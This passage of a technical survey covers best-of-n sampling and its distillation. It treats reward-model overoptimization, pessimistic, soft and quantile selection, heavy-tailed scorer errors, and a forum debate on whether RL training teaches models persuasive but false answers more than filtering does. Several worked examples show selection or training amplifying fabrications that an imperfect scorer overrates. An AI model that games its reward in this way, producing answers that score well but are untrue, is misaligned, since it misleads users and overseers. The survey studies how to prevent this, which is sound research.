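Best-of-n does best at n = 44, where it returns a good response about 95% of the time. By n = 1,024 it usually returns the fabrication, even though the scorer gives exactly the right score to 99.9% of the model's responses. An operator who checked the scorer on a few hundred ordinary responses would probably miss the problem.

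Whether quality eventually falls depends on whether correct or incorrect answers get the highest scores. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a comparison between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Going from one sample to two improves accuracy if the scorer ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one more than half the time. With many samples, accuracy depends only on the upper tails of the score distributions for correct and incorrect answers.

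Suppose both groups' scores follow normal distributions. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution is very roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. If correct answers have the higher mean but incorrect answers have the larger standard deviation, the two maxima meet at about

n = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher on average than incorrect ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the scores of incorrect answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the crossover comes at about 7 samples. At 1.3 it comes at about 260, and at 1.2 at about 270,000. Beyond the crossover, accuracy falls towards zero. This estimate is crude because it ignores how common correct answers are, but it shows that the safe value of n depends heavily on how widely the scores of incorrect answers vary,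 which operators rarely measure.

Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a model with a mathematics or programming problem. Correct answers had higher average scores, but incorrect answers often had a wider spread, a combination that eventually lowers accuracy as more samples are drawn. They also tested a rule that fits two normal distributions to the scores so far, assumes the one with the higher mean represents correct answers, and stops sampling at the estimated crossover. The rule improved accuracy on problems where ordinary best-of-n declined, but stopping early brought no gain where accuracy was still rising.

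### Pessimistic selection

Best-of-n has one setting, n, which controls both how widely it searches and how much it trusts the scorer. Huang and colleagues separate the two. Their method aims for the distribution

q(y) = p(y) × max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

where r(y) is the score and λ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses that score below λ disappear, and above λ the weight rises in a straight line. Ideal KL-regularized RL has exponential weights instead. The linear weights come from replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average squared difference between the ratio q(y)/p(y) and 1, taken over draws from the reference model. Squaring makes large ratios very expensive, so the policy avoids piling probability onto rare responses. Huang and colleagues call this pessimism, because a rare response with an outstanding score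 is the kind most likely to owe that score to an error.

The algorithm first draws n responses and uses their scores to estimate λ. It then goes through a set of draws, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one more ordinary draw.

With β set to about δ/√C, the regret is provably at most a constant times √C × δ, which matches the limit for any method. Drawing more samples never pushes the regret above this bound. In the example, C is 10 for a policy that gives only good responses, so β should be 0.01. Solving for λ gives 0.802, and the method then returns a good response 98.0% of the time and the fabrication 2.0% of the time, however many samples the operator draws. However, the method needs more samples than a well-tuned best-of-n, and setting β this way requires δ and C, which an operator seldom knows.

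Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on school mathematics, competition mathematics and multiple-choice science questions. With Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini as the reference model and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy on the school problems by 5.6% relative to the reference model, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for each task but kept n at 8,192.

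The guarantee covers the worst errors a scorer with a given δ could make, but real reward models may be wrong in more predictable ways. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) builds on this idea with another pessimistic version of best-of-n, which needs only one reward model and doesn't retrain it.

### Win rate instead of average reward

A year later, Adam Block, who co-wrote that analysis, partly defended best-of-n in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). Sriraman and Block object to measuring a scorer by its squared error, because multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not the response that best-of-n picks. Developers also usually train reward models on comparisons, so there may be no true numerical reward to compare the scores with.

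They instead measure the scorer by its pairwise error, which is how often it disagrees with the true preference between two ordinary responses. They measure the result by its true win rate against the reference model. Up to constants and a logarithmic factor, the regret in win rate is then at most n times the pairwise error, plus the part of the desired policy's probability that an n-fold amplification can't reproduce. They prove that no method can do much better, so best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal.

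The mathematical results in the two papers are consistent, but the earlier paper is about optimizing average reward, while Sriraman and Block focus on win rate. In the earlier paper, best-of-n fails when a small set of responses carries a large amount of reward. Those responses greatly affect average reward but barely affect win rate. Win rate is probably the more sensible measure for everyday chat answers. When average reward matters more, the earlier analysis applies, and Sriraman and Block acknowledge that a low pairwise error then guarantees very little.

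Best-of-n still gets worse when n is too large, whichever measure we use. Sriraman and Block propose drawing n responses, keeping the top fraction 1/M by score, and returning one of those at random. This is Taylor's quantilizer applied to a finite sample. M limits how much more likely a response can become than it was under the base model, and increasing n only makes the cut-off more accurate. Sriraman and Block also construct cases where the pessimistic method has a far worse win rate than this rule.

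### Soft and regularized variants

Another way to weaken selection is soft best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random, weighted by score. As n grows, it approaches ideal KL-regularized RL. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) tested it on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, using a 1-billion-parameter model and up to 256 samples. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n gave more harmful answers at large n, and softer selection reduced this effect. Regularized best-of-n, proposed by Jinnai and colleagues in 2024, still picks the highest-scoring candidate, but first adjusts each score to favour candidates close to the reference model's usual output.

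The table shows how often each method would return the fabrication in the example with unlimited samples, and includes best-of-1,024 for comparison. In the last column, the scorer's error is larger, with the fabrication rated at 3, but every method keeps the same settings.

| Method | Fabrication scored at 1 | Fabrication scored at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,024 | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| Soft best-of-n, weights exp(score/0.1) | 2.6% | nearly 100% |
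| Pessimistic selection, β = 0.01 | 2.0% | 21.8% |
| Random pick from the top tenth | 1.0% | 1.0% |

All three alternatives work well when the overestimate is small. Only the last is unaffected by the size of the error, because it uses just the order of the scores.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that the right amount of pessimism varies from prompt to prompt. They rescale scores to between 0 and 1 and look at how many responses score near the maximum. On one prompt, 10% of responses might score above 0.99, and on another only one in 10,000. When such scores are common, strong selection gains little and mostly picks out errors in the score, so they recommend the chi-squared penalty. When such scores are rare, the pessimistic method selects too weakly to reach them, so they recommend soft best-of-n. Their own method uses the highest scores in each batch to estimate how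 common near-maximum scores are, then chooses a penalty between the two.

In Hsu and colleagues' tests with up to 1,024 samples, best-of-n typically improved and then declined, while the pessimistic method levelled off early. The adaptive method reached higher true rewards than the pessimistic one and did not decline. The theory behind the adaptive method is less secure than these results because it compares upper limits on the two approaches' regret, not the regret itself. Hsu and colleagues also warn that their estimate of crowding is noisy with fewer than about 50 samples.

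### Heavy-tailed errors

Hsu and colleagues use "heavy tail" to mean a crowded top. Kwa and colleagues use it to mean nearly the opposite, that a few responses have extraordinarily large scores. Their results described earlier concern policies with a high reward and a tiny KL divergence. They also study what happens to true quality by splitting the score into a true value V and an error X.

If the true value V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the KL penalty works as intended. Relaxing it lets ideal RL make the average true value arbitrarily high. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies have enormous scores but barely diverge from the reference model and have no more true value than it does.

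Selection has the same weakness. Suppose the true value V follows a standard normal distribution and we keep only responses in the top 1/400 by score. If the error X is also standard normal, the responses we keep have an average true value of about 2.2. If instead X exceeds t with probability 1/t² for any t above 1, that average is only about 0.1, and it falls to about 0.02 when we tighten the cut-off to the top 1/10,000. This happens because an extreme score now nearly always comes from an extreme error on an ordinary response. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under slightly stronger conditions on the tails, the average true value approaches the reference model's average as the threshold rises.

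They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed. The evidence for Starling was less clear on random strings of tokens. The search for high-scoring strings described earlier found a best score of 2.24, compared with 0.33 for typical responses, which is nothing like the outliers the theorem requires. But the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings, and newer reward models could behave differently.

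Gao and colleagues clearly measured overoptimization, although the theorem might seem to rule it out if reward models have light tails. Kwa and colleagues think the explanation is that errors aren't independent of quality. In their example, V is standard normal, and the scorer is exactly right about very good and very bad responses but adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 whenever V is between −1 and 1. The scores are unbiased at every level of quality, but a response with a score of 6 is far more likely to be a mediocre one with a large positive error than an exceptional one. As selection gets stronger, mediocre responses make up more of those selected.

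### Does selection keep good qualities together?

So far the flaws of the score have mattered more than the method that uses it. A dispute in the comments on Buck Shlegeris's 2022 post concerned the method. Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, had written that RLHF didn't seem worse than prompting or filtering as a way to get useful work out of a model. Filtering here means generating several outputs and keeping those that people approve of, as best-of-n does. David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, replied with an argument in four steps:

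1. Human feedback is systematically wrong. For example, people prefer an impressive confabulation to "I don't know."
2. In the text that models learn from, the features people use to judge an answer go together with the features they care about. Answers that look well reasoned are more often coherent and consistent with other sources. A model trained to predict text keeps some of these correlations.
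3. RL puts pressure on the model to break the correlations and produce only the features that people judge by.
4. Filtering leaves the correlations in place, so outputs that pass the filter are more likely to have the qualities people thought they were selecting for.

Shlegeris accepted the first two steps and was unsure about the others.

Erik Jenner gave a simple model of the last two. Let X be how good an answer looks and Y how true it is, with both normally distributed and positively correlated. To add some numbers, suppose each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation is 0.6. The best-looking of 1,000 samples then has an average X of 3.24 and an average Y 0.6 times as large, or 1.94. If we instead changed the language model so that the mean of X rose to 3.24 and nothing else changed, a typical answer would look just as good, but the average Y would still be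 0.

Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, described how training might cause such a shift. In the example, a model has three submodules. A optimizes for answers that are both true and persuasive, B for truth alone, and C for persuasiveness alone. The model gives them weights that add up to 1, and each contributes a random amount with its own mean. An answer's truth is the weighted sum of A's and B's contributions, and its persuasiveness is the weighted sum of A's and C's.

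Suppose the weights start at 1/3 each, the means are 1 for A and B and 2 for C, and all the standard deviations are 1. Average truth then starts at 0.67 and average persuasiveness at 1. RL that rewards persuasiveness and can change only the weights will put all the weight on C, the most persuasive submodule. Average persuasiveness rises to 2, and average truth falls to 0. Selection can reach the same persuasiveness with about 36 samples, and average truth rises to 1.17 because A contributes to both qualities.

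If A had the highest mean, RL would give it all the weight and the answers would be both true and persuasive. Marks also pointed out that selection can require an impractical number of samples. If C's mean is 5, the RL-trained model has an average persuasiveness of 5, and an answer that persuasive turns up about once in ten billion draws from the original model.

### The replies

Shlegeris's main answer was that ideal RL with a KL penalty and best-of-n both only reweight the reference model's distribution by score. Two answers with equal scores therefore keep their relative odds under either method, and among answers with a given score, the proportion that are true is the same as in the reference model.

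In Jenner's example, the ideal RL policy that raises the average X to 3.24 also raises the average Y to 1.94, the same as selection. Its KL divergence is 5.3 nats, compared with 8.2 nats for the policy that shifts X alone, so the penalty discourages breaking the correlation. This is true in general because the KL divergence splits into one part for changes in how often each score occurs and another for changes among answers with equal scores. The second part adds to the penalty without adding reward, so it is zero for the ideal policy.

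Davidad answered that real training might not reach this ideal, and that the model could collapse onto a few high-reward outputs before the penalty had much effect. Lawrence Chan (LawrenceC) replied that one should then use a larger penalty. Jenner, who had briefly agreed with davidad, said he had not been thinking of the reweighting result and was now much less sure.

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, pointed out that Marks's example depends on the model being unable to represent the distribution that selection produces. The model's weights must add up to 1, so more persuasiveness from C leaves less room for truth. Christiano argued that, with a KL penalty, only a capability limit of this kind can produce such a mismatch. Marks thought the important limit was the fixed form of the model's output, not the sum of the weights, but he had little confidence in the example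 himself. Best-of-n doesn't fail in the example, whereas real best-of-n does overoptimize, so the example probably doesn't model the failures people observe.

Chan's earlier example of one adversarial sentence with an enormous mistaken reward supports filtering for a different reason: the sentence dominates the output of ideal RL but hardly affects thresholding. But Chan didn't conclude that filtering is safe in general. RL regularly produces text 30 nats or more from the original model, and best-of-n would need about ten trillion samples to go that far. People may consider filtering safer simply because nobody filters that hard.

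Rohin Shah suggested that selection might even be worse than training in one respect. Training can change how a model produces its answers, but selection can reach a high score only by finding more and more extreme outputs, and at the extremes, answers that look good may no longer be good. Davidad expected this to matter little, because he thought some of the most convincing answers would also be among the most useful. Jenner was less confident, because if people trust simple answers more and the simplest answers tend to be false, the answers people approve of most could be bad under either method.

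### Which steps hold up

Theoretical results establish the fourth step in a narrow sense. Best-of-n preserves whatever relationship between score and quality the reference model has. But in that relationship, quality can fall as the score gets high, as it does in the fabrication example and in the data of Yano and colleagues, so preserving it doesn't guarantee good answers.

The third step is false for ideal KL-regularized RL but could still be true of real training. The trained policies that Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested fell well short of the ideal, so part of the change in those models did not improve the score. Nobody has shown that this extra change tends to widen the gap between how good responses look and how good they are, and it might only affect style.

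The experiments at equal proxy reward give the third step little support, because the two methods produced responses of similar quality. In the results from Gao and colleagues that Shlegeris cited in the thread, RL reached the higher peak. We would expect this if Shah is right about extreme outputs, but the experiments didn't test his explanation.

Davidad's objection to this evidence still stands. He distinguished the learned reward, the judgment of a person who clicks approve or disapprove, and the verdict a whole research group would reach with unlimited time. The gold model represents the person's judgment, but the first step of his argument is about how that judgment differs from the research group's verdict. The participants largely took that step and the next one for granted. To test the whole argument, someone would have to compare selection and training at equal levels of approval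 from ordinary raters, then have experts check at length which answers were true.

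## Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Best-of-64 generates 64 responses to every prompt and discards 63 of them. Best-of-n distillation does most of this computation once, during training. A developer fine-tunes a model, the student, until one sample from it has roughly the same distribution as a best-of-n output.

In experiments so far, models trained to imitate best-of-n have come fairly close to it without matching it, and the best of them beat RL-trained models at the same KL divergence from the reference model. However, these models have new weights, so the guarantees that come from selecting among a fixed model's outputs no longer apply.

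### Two ways to miss the target

Without ties, best-of-n returns response y with probability

t(y) = n × F(y)^(n−1) × p(y),

where p is the reference model and F(y) is the chance that one draw from it scores no higher than y. If the student's distribution is q, we can measure its distance from the target t in two directions. The forward KL divergence, KL(t ‖ q), averages over responses that best-of-n would return. The backward divergence, KL(q ‖ t), averages over the student's own responses.

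The forward and backward KL divergences are both zero when the student matches best-of-n exactly, but they penalize different mistakes. Suppose best-of-n returns each of two good answers half the time and almost never returns a bad one. A student that gives each good answer 45% of the time and the bad one 10% has a forward divergence of only 0.11 nats, but its backward divergence is very large. A student that always gives the same good answer has a backward divergence of 0.69 nats and a very large forward divergence.

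Dai and Du (2026) draw the same contrast in their tutorial, *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*. Training on the forward divergence spreads probability over all successful responses but may also put some on responses that fail. Training on the backward divergence avoids failing responses but may drop some successful ones.

### Training on the winners

The simplest method is to draw n responses to each prompt, keep the best one, and run ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the responses kept. This minimizes the forward divergence, KL(t ‖ q), because lowering it is equivalent to raising the average log-probability that q assigns to the target's responses. Dong and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2023, called RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), and Meta used another in the rejection sampling step for Llama 2 the same year. Both repeat the procedure over several rounds.

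When the scorer only marks answers right or wrong, developers often train on every response that passes instead of one per prompt. Dai and Du point out that this weights each prompt by how often the model already solves it, so prompts it never solves contribute nothing. Best-of-n training uses one response for every prompt, even if all n are wrong.

Training on winners alone has given disappointing results. Gui and colleagues tried it with n = 8 and saw only a marginal improvement over the reference model. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, tested it on movie reviews and could not get a good trade-off between reward and divergence.

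Gui and colleagues describe the method as valid in theory but inefficient with data. Some arithmetic suggests why. If a student learned best-of-8 perfectly, the average log-probability of a winning response would rise by at most 1.20 nats, the KL divergence of best-of-8 from the reference model. A response of 100 tokens might have a log-probability of around −100 nats. About 1% of the training signal therefore concerns what made the response a winner, while the rest reflects which of many possible wordings happened to come up.

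### Adding the losers

BoNBoN, the method that Gui and colleagues developed after finding that best-of-n is nearly optimal for win rate, also uses the worst of the n responses. For each prompt, it minimizes

α × [−ln q(best)] + (1 − α) × [ln(q(best)/q(worst)) − ln(p(best)/p(worst)) − m]².

The term weighted by α is supervised training on the best response. The squared term is smallest when the student's log odds of the best response over the worst exceed the reference model's by a fixed margin m.

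They derive m instead of tuning it. Under best-of-n, a response of rank u gains ln n + (n − 1) × ln u in log-probability, so the best response gains more than the worst by (n − 1) × (ln u_best − ln u_worst). We can average this with the waiting times from the KL derivation. The best response corresponds to the shortest of n waits, which averages 1/n, and the worst to the longest, which averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. Subtracting gives

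m = (n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)).

For n = 8, the margin is 18.15 nats, about 15 times the 1.20 nats available from the winners alone. The geometric mean of the odds of best over worst should therefore grow by a factor of about 76 million. This is consistent with the n-fold cap, which limits any response to becoming eight times as likely, because the increase comes mainly from making bad responses extremely unlikely.

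A student trained on the squared term alone can widen the margin by lowering the probability of both responses, as long as the loser's falls further. Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. Supervised training on the winners prevents this by keeping their probability high. Gui and colleagues set α to 0.005, which makes the two terms contribute about equally.

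*BoNBoN Alignment* treats best-of-n as the minimizer of both terms in its loss, but best-of-n exactly minimizes only the supervised term. The other term is a squared loss that penalizes deviations from a target margin, and best-of-n meets that margin only on average, with much variation between pairs. With unlimited data and n = 2, the squared term is lowest for a policy that weights responses by exp(2u), where u is a response's reward quantile under the base model. That policy has a win rate of 65.7%, compared with 66.7% for best-of-n. At n = 8 the gap is larger, with roughly 81% for the squared term's minimizer and 88.9% for best-of-n. The supervised term may therefore do more than prevent drift.

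Using the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, Gui and colleagues drew eight responses for each of 106,754 dialogues and 14,764 Reddit posts. BoNBoN came closer to best-of-8 than either term did alone. Its win rate in one dialogue comparison was about 85%, where the maximum was 88.9%. It also had a better trade-off than DPO and IPO, even when those methods trained on the same best and worst responses. Changing the margin from its derived value either lowered the win rate substantially or made responses much longer.

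The baselines did not include PPO or any other online RL method. Gui and colleagues suggest that the usual advantage of online training over training on a fixed dataset may be artificial, but they leave that comparison to future work.

### Reinforcement learning with ranks as rewards

Amini and colleagues minimize the backward divergence instead. Substituting the formula for t(y) into it gives

−KL(q ‖ t) = (n − 1) × (average of ln F(y) over the student's responses) − KL(q ‖ p) + ln n.

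The last term is constant, so this is KL-regularized RL with ln F(y) as the reward and β equal to 1/(n − 1). A developer can imitate best-of-n with an ordinary RL algorithm by replacing each score with the logarithm of its rank, as Amini and colleagues did with PPO.

The logarithm makes differences near the bottom of the ranking matter much more than differences near the top. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 10th raises the reward by 2.30, while moving from the 90th to the 99th raises it by only 0.10, so training mostly pushes the student away from bad responses. The reward also can't exceed zero, so an adversarial sentence with a mistaken score of 100,000 gets barely more reward than any other response near the top. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), whose Google DeepMind paper *BOND* uses the same reward, conjecture that these properties make the reward harder to exploit than a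 raw score.

To estimate F, Amini and colleagues draw a batch of responses to each prompt from the reference model before training and count how many score lower than a given response. On all 5,000 training prompts, the score distributions estimated from 250 draws were statistically indistinguishable from those estimated from 600. Since n is only a parameter in the objective, imitating best-of-1,000 needs no more draws than imitating best-of-10.

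Training with a larger n requires more accurate ranks, because the objective multiplies any error in ln F by n − 1. At n = 100, mistaking a rank of 0.98 for 0.99 changes the target log-probability by about 1 nat, and errors of that size are common when ranks are estimated from 200 draws. Amini and colleagues smoothed the ranks with a fitted curve when they trained at n = 100.

They first tested the method on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the scorer. They trained models with this method, PPO, DPO and BoNBoN, each at several strengths, and checked which models were on the frontier, meaning that no other trained model had both a higher score and a lower KL divergence.

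| Method | Share of the win rate–KL frontier | Share of the average reward–KL frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-n | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

These shares are a rough measure, because a method can gain frontier points just by having more runs at strengths where other methods have few. True best-of-n had a better trade-off than every student, even when its KL divergence was assumed to equal the formula's upper bound.

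The other test was summarizing Reddit posts at n = 100, with a larger reward model scoring the summaries. Variational best-of-n clearly beat PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, and the two were about equal at 0.75 and 1. Best-of-100 scored highest at every temperature. For a sample post about a couple stuck in a routine, the reference model's summary scored 3.08, PPO's 4.59, the variational student's 6.79 and best-of-100's 9.18. The test used only one training strength each for PPO and the variational method, so it is better evidence about reward than about the trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

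### BOND

Sessa and colleagues combine the two directions into one objective, a weighted form of the Jeffreys divergence:

(1 − a) × KL(t ‖ q) + a × KL(q ‖ t).

The forward part is supervised training on winners, and the backward part is RL on log ranks. The experiments tested the combination on summarizing news articles with T5, a Google language model, using 16 draws per prompt to estimate ranks. At n = 8, an equal mix brought the student close to best-of-8 in both the forward and backward directions. It raised the rank of the student's responses about as much as backward training alone, and more than forward training alone. The results at n = 4 and n = 16 were similar.

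Large values of n are a problem for this approach too, because rank errors matter more and each winner requires n draws. Sessa and colleagues therefore keep n small and repeat the distillation. The student learns to imitate the best-of-n output of a second model, called the anchor, which starts as the reference model and is updated to track the student as it improves.

Their practical version, J-BOND, uses n = 2 and needs only three responses per prompt. Each training step works as follows:

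1. Draw one response from the student and two from the anchor, and score all three.
2. Fine-tune the student on the better of the anchor's two responses.
3. Give the student's own response a reward of −ln 16 if it scores below both anchor responses, and 0 otherwise. Update the student with this reward and a penalty for moving away from the anchor.
4. Move the anchor's weights a small fraction of the way towards the student's, for example 2%.

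This reward is a crude approximation of ln F. A response of median quality scores below both anchor responses a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −(ln 16)/4 = ln 0.5, or about −0.69, which is the value of ln F at the median.

On Gemma 7B, an open Google model, Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with REINFORCE, a simpler RL algorithm than PPO, which they ran with four strengths of KL penalty. J-BOND reached higher reward than all four REINFORCE runs at the same divergence. Moving the anchor gradually also gave lower divergence at the same reward than replacing it every 50 steps. The Gemma experiments don't compare J-BOND with best-of-n, so only the smaller T5 experiments show how closely a BOND student matches its target.

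Google used J-BOND to train Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1, all released in 2024. Its 2025 technical report on Gemma 3 describes an RL phase based on an improved version of BOND.

### How repetition compounds

Suppose a student model reproduces best-of-8 exactly. If we draw eight responses from the student and keep the best, we get the best of eight winners, each chosen from eight original draws, which is the same as best-of-64 from the original model. In general, with a fixed score and exact imitation, k rounds of best-of-n equal one round of best-of-nᵏ.

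| Rounds of best-of-8 | Equivalent to | KL limit (nats) | Largest amplification | Draws per training prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best-of-8 | 1.20 | 8-fold | 8 |
| 2 | best-of-64 | 3.17 | 64-fold | 16 |
| 3 | best-of-512 | 5.24 | 512-fold | 24 |
| 4 | best-of-4,096 | 7.32 | 4,096-fold | 32 |

Repeating the process removes the main practical limit on best-of-n, which is that the number of samples needed rises steeply with each additional nat. Every round of best-of-8 after the first adds about 2 nats and still takes only eight draws per prompt. Sixteen rounds of best-of-2 would reach 10.1 nats with 32 draws per prompt, about as far as a single round would get with the 60,000 samples in OpenAI's estimate.

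Sessa and colleagues saw this pattern in the news summaries. Students trained once on best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 eventually stopped improving, sooner for smaller n. Students trained repeatedly on best-of-2 or best-of-4 kept improving, with essentially the same trade-off between rank and KL divergence as the students trained once.

Overoptimization compounds in the same way. In the earlier example with the overrated fabrication, five rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to best-of-1,024, which returns the fabrication most of the time. The training looks mild throughout because no round selects among more than four responses.

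If the developer updates the reward model between rounds, the result no longer equals best-of-nᵏ, because the rounds rank responses differently. The amplification limit of nᵏ still holds as long as the imitation is exact. With a moving anchor, it is harder to say how many rounds have taken place. J-BOND's divergence from the reference model grew steadily throughout training. Sessa and colleagues count it as an advantage that the developer doesn't have to choose a strength in advance, though the developer still has to decide when to stop training.

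### Where repetition ends

If a model learns to imitate its own best-of-n output exactly, and this is repeated forever, all the probability ends up on the highest-scoring response. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) describes this end point as the equilibrium of a two-player game. Each player chooses a policy, and its payoff is the average logarithm of the chance that its response scores at least as high as the other player's. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching policies.

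Adding a KL penalty to the game makes its equilibrium less extreme. Repeated best-of-n reaches this equilibrium if the developer mixes the new policy with the previous one and the original reference model in suitable proportions after every round.

The logarithm makes this game hard to solve, so Yang and colleagues replace it with the plain win rate. This turns the problem into one that other researchers had already studied as a way of training models by self-play. The solution, which they call win rate dominance (WIND), satisfies

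q(y) = p(y) × exp(w(y)/β) / Z,

where w(y) is how often y beats a response from q itself. The policy with the best trade-off between win rate and KL divergence has the same form, except that it measures w(y) against the reference model. For small β, the equilibria of the two games are nearly the same, and the difference between them shrinks exponentially as β falls.

Training with WIND takes less compute than repeated distillation. The algorithm draws two responses per prompt from the current student, has a judge pick the better one, and fits the student's log-probabilities to the outcome by least squares. One comparison is a very noisy estimate of a win rate, but the squared loss averages out the noise across the training data. The judge can be another language model that compares responses without scoring them.

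Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds, with 20,000 prompts per round. For comparison, they also ran SPPO, an earlier self-play method, and a variant of J-BOND. The table shows the scores after the third round.

| Method | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Common sense (HellaSwag) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Chat, out of 10 (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIND | 77.2 | 79.3 | 65.9 | 8.20 |
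| J-BOND variant | 76.1 | 77.4 | 65.8 | 7.78 |
| SPPO | 74.9 | 80.9 | 65.6 | 7.91 |

WIND also took less time to generate its training data. Most of the differences in scores are small, and benchmark scores don't measure how much reward each method gained per nat of divergence. The experiment supports WIND as a faster training method but doesn't show where it falls on the reward–KL frontier.

### Training a model to be sampled n times

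These methods all aim for a model that needs only one sample. Chow and colleagues developed inference-aware fine-tuning, which instead keeps best-of-n at run time and trains the model to work well with it. Dai and Du explain that the training objective applies to the response that best-of-n selects, not to a typical response from the model.

This can favour a different model. Suppose each problem in some class can be solved by only one of two methods, A or B, and the model can't tell which. Method A solves 60% of the problems and method B solves the other 40%. A model that answers only once does best by always using A, which makes it right 60% of the time. Drawing more samples from that model doesn't help, since they all use A. A model that picks A or B with equal probability is right only 50% of the time with one sample, but with a reliable checker it reaches 75% with two samples and 99.6%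 with eight.

The supervised version of the method raises the probability that best-of-n would return an expert's response, partly by lowering the probability of the responses that best-of-n already selects. The RL version maximizes the reward of the selected response, and that reward can come from a better source than the scorer used at run time. According to Dai and Du, this lets training compensate for some of the scorer's errors.

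Running best-of-n on the newly trained model still requires n samples per answer. It can make a behaviour at most n times as likely as it is in that model without best-of-n. If training has made a behaviour 100 times as likely, best-of-8 on top of that could make it up to 800 times as likely as it was originally.

### What a student no longer guarantees

A student distilled from best-of-n can show a behaviour more than n times as often as the reference model does, even if it matches best-of-n closely on average. For example, if the reference model shows a behaviour once in a million responses, best-of-64 shows it at most 64 times in a million. A student with a backward divergence of 0.1 nats from best-of-64 could show it 2% of the time, 20,000 times as often as the reference model. If the 0.1 nats is a forward divergence, the student could show it 9% of the time.

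This doesn't mean that distilled students are likely to do such things, but the experiments above measured rewards, win rates, benchmark scores, lengths and KL divergences, none of which would reliably reveal a rare new behaviour. Forward training gives the weakest protection because it doesn't use the student's own outputs.

The KL formula for best-of-n also doesn't apply to the student, so researchers have to use samples to estimate the student's divergence. These estimates can fail to reflect obvious changes, such as the doubled response lengths Gui and colleagues found.

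An operator could recover some of the protection by filtering the student's responses. The operator would compute each response's probability under the student and under the reference model, and discard the response if the student's probability was more than n times the reference model's. If 90% of responses pass this filter, none of them is more than n/0.9 times as likely as it was under the reference model. Dai and Du describe a related correction that draws several candidates from a fine-tuned model and reweights them towards the ideal KL-regularized policy. Both corrections run the reference model alongside the student or fine-tuned model, which uses some of the compute that training was meant to save.

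Distillation can also change behaviour on prompts outside the training set. Training a student on best-of-n answers to medical questions changes the weights it also uses to write poems, so its poems may change too. Applying best-of-n only to medical questions, without training, leaves the model's poems unchanged.

Such generalization is often useful. Amini and colleagues trained their summarizers only on posts from two forums about relationships, then tested them on posts from the rest of Reddit. The trained models' win rates mostly did not differ significantly between familiar and unfamiliar forums. This was a mild test because the task and format stayed the same. Best-of-n also did equally well on both groups of forums, but in its case this was because the scorer checks every answer, including answers to unfamiliar prompts. A trained model answers without that check and has to be retrained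 to benefit from later improvements to the scorer.

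## How well models behave before assistant training

Pretrained models can already write helpful and harmless responses, but how often they do depends heavily on the prompt and their training data. We can't learn how often from most best-of-n experiments, because they sampled from fine-tuned models. Mudgal and colleagues started from what they describe as a pretrained model, but their win rates only compare its selected responses with its ordinary ones. To find out how often a pretrained model behaves well, we need an absolute measure, such as the share of harmful requests it refuses.

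### Selecting from a pretrained model

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, selected from pretrained models without a reward model. Their method favours responses that the model itself considers likely. If p(y) is the model's probability of response y, they aim for

q(y) = p(y)^α / Z

with α = 4. This is the same as the ideal KL-regularized RL policy with ln p(y) as the reward and β = 1/(α − 1), or 1/3.

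Lowering the sampling temperature differs from sampling from Karan and Du's target because it adjusts probabilities one token at a time. Suppose a model can write only three responses. One starts with the word A and has a probability of 40%, and the other two start with B and have 30% each. Karan and Du's target gives the first response 61%. Sampling at the matching temperature of 1/4 gives it only 16%, because B is the more likely first word, at 60%, and the low temperature raises its probability further before the model reaches the second word.

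The algorithm samples approximately from the target by repeatedly picking a random position in the draft, rewriting everything after it, and using the probabilities of the two versions to decide which to keep. It generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table compares the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model from Alibaba, with those for a version that Karan and Du trained with RL on mathematics problems.

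| Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Karan and Du's method | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| General helpfulness (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 7.05 | 5.29 | 8.59 | 7.62 |

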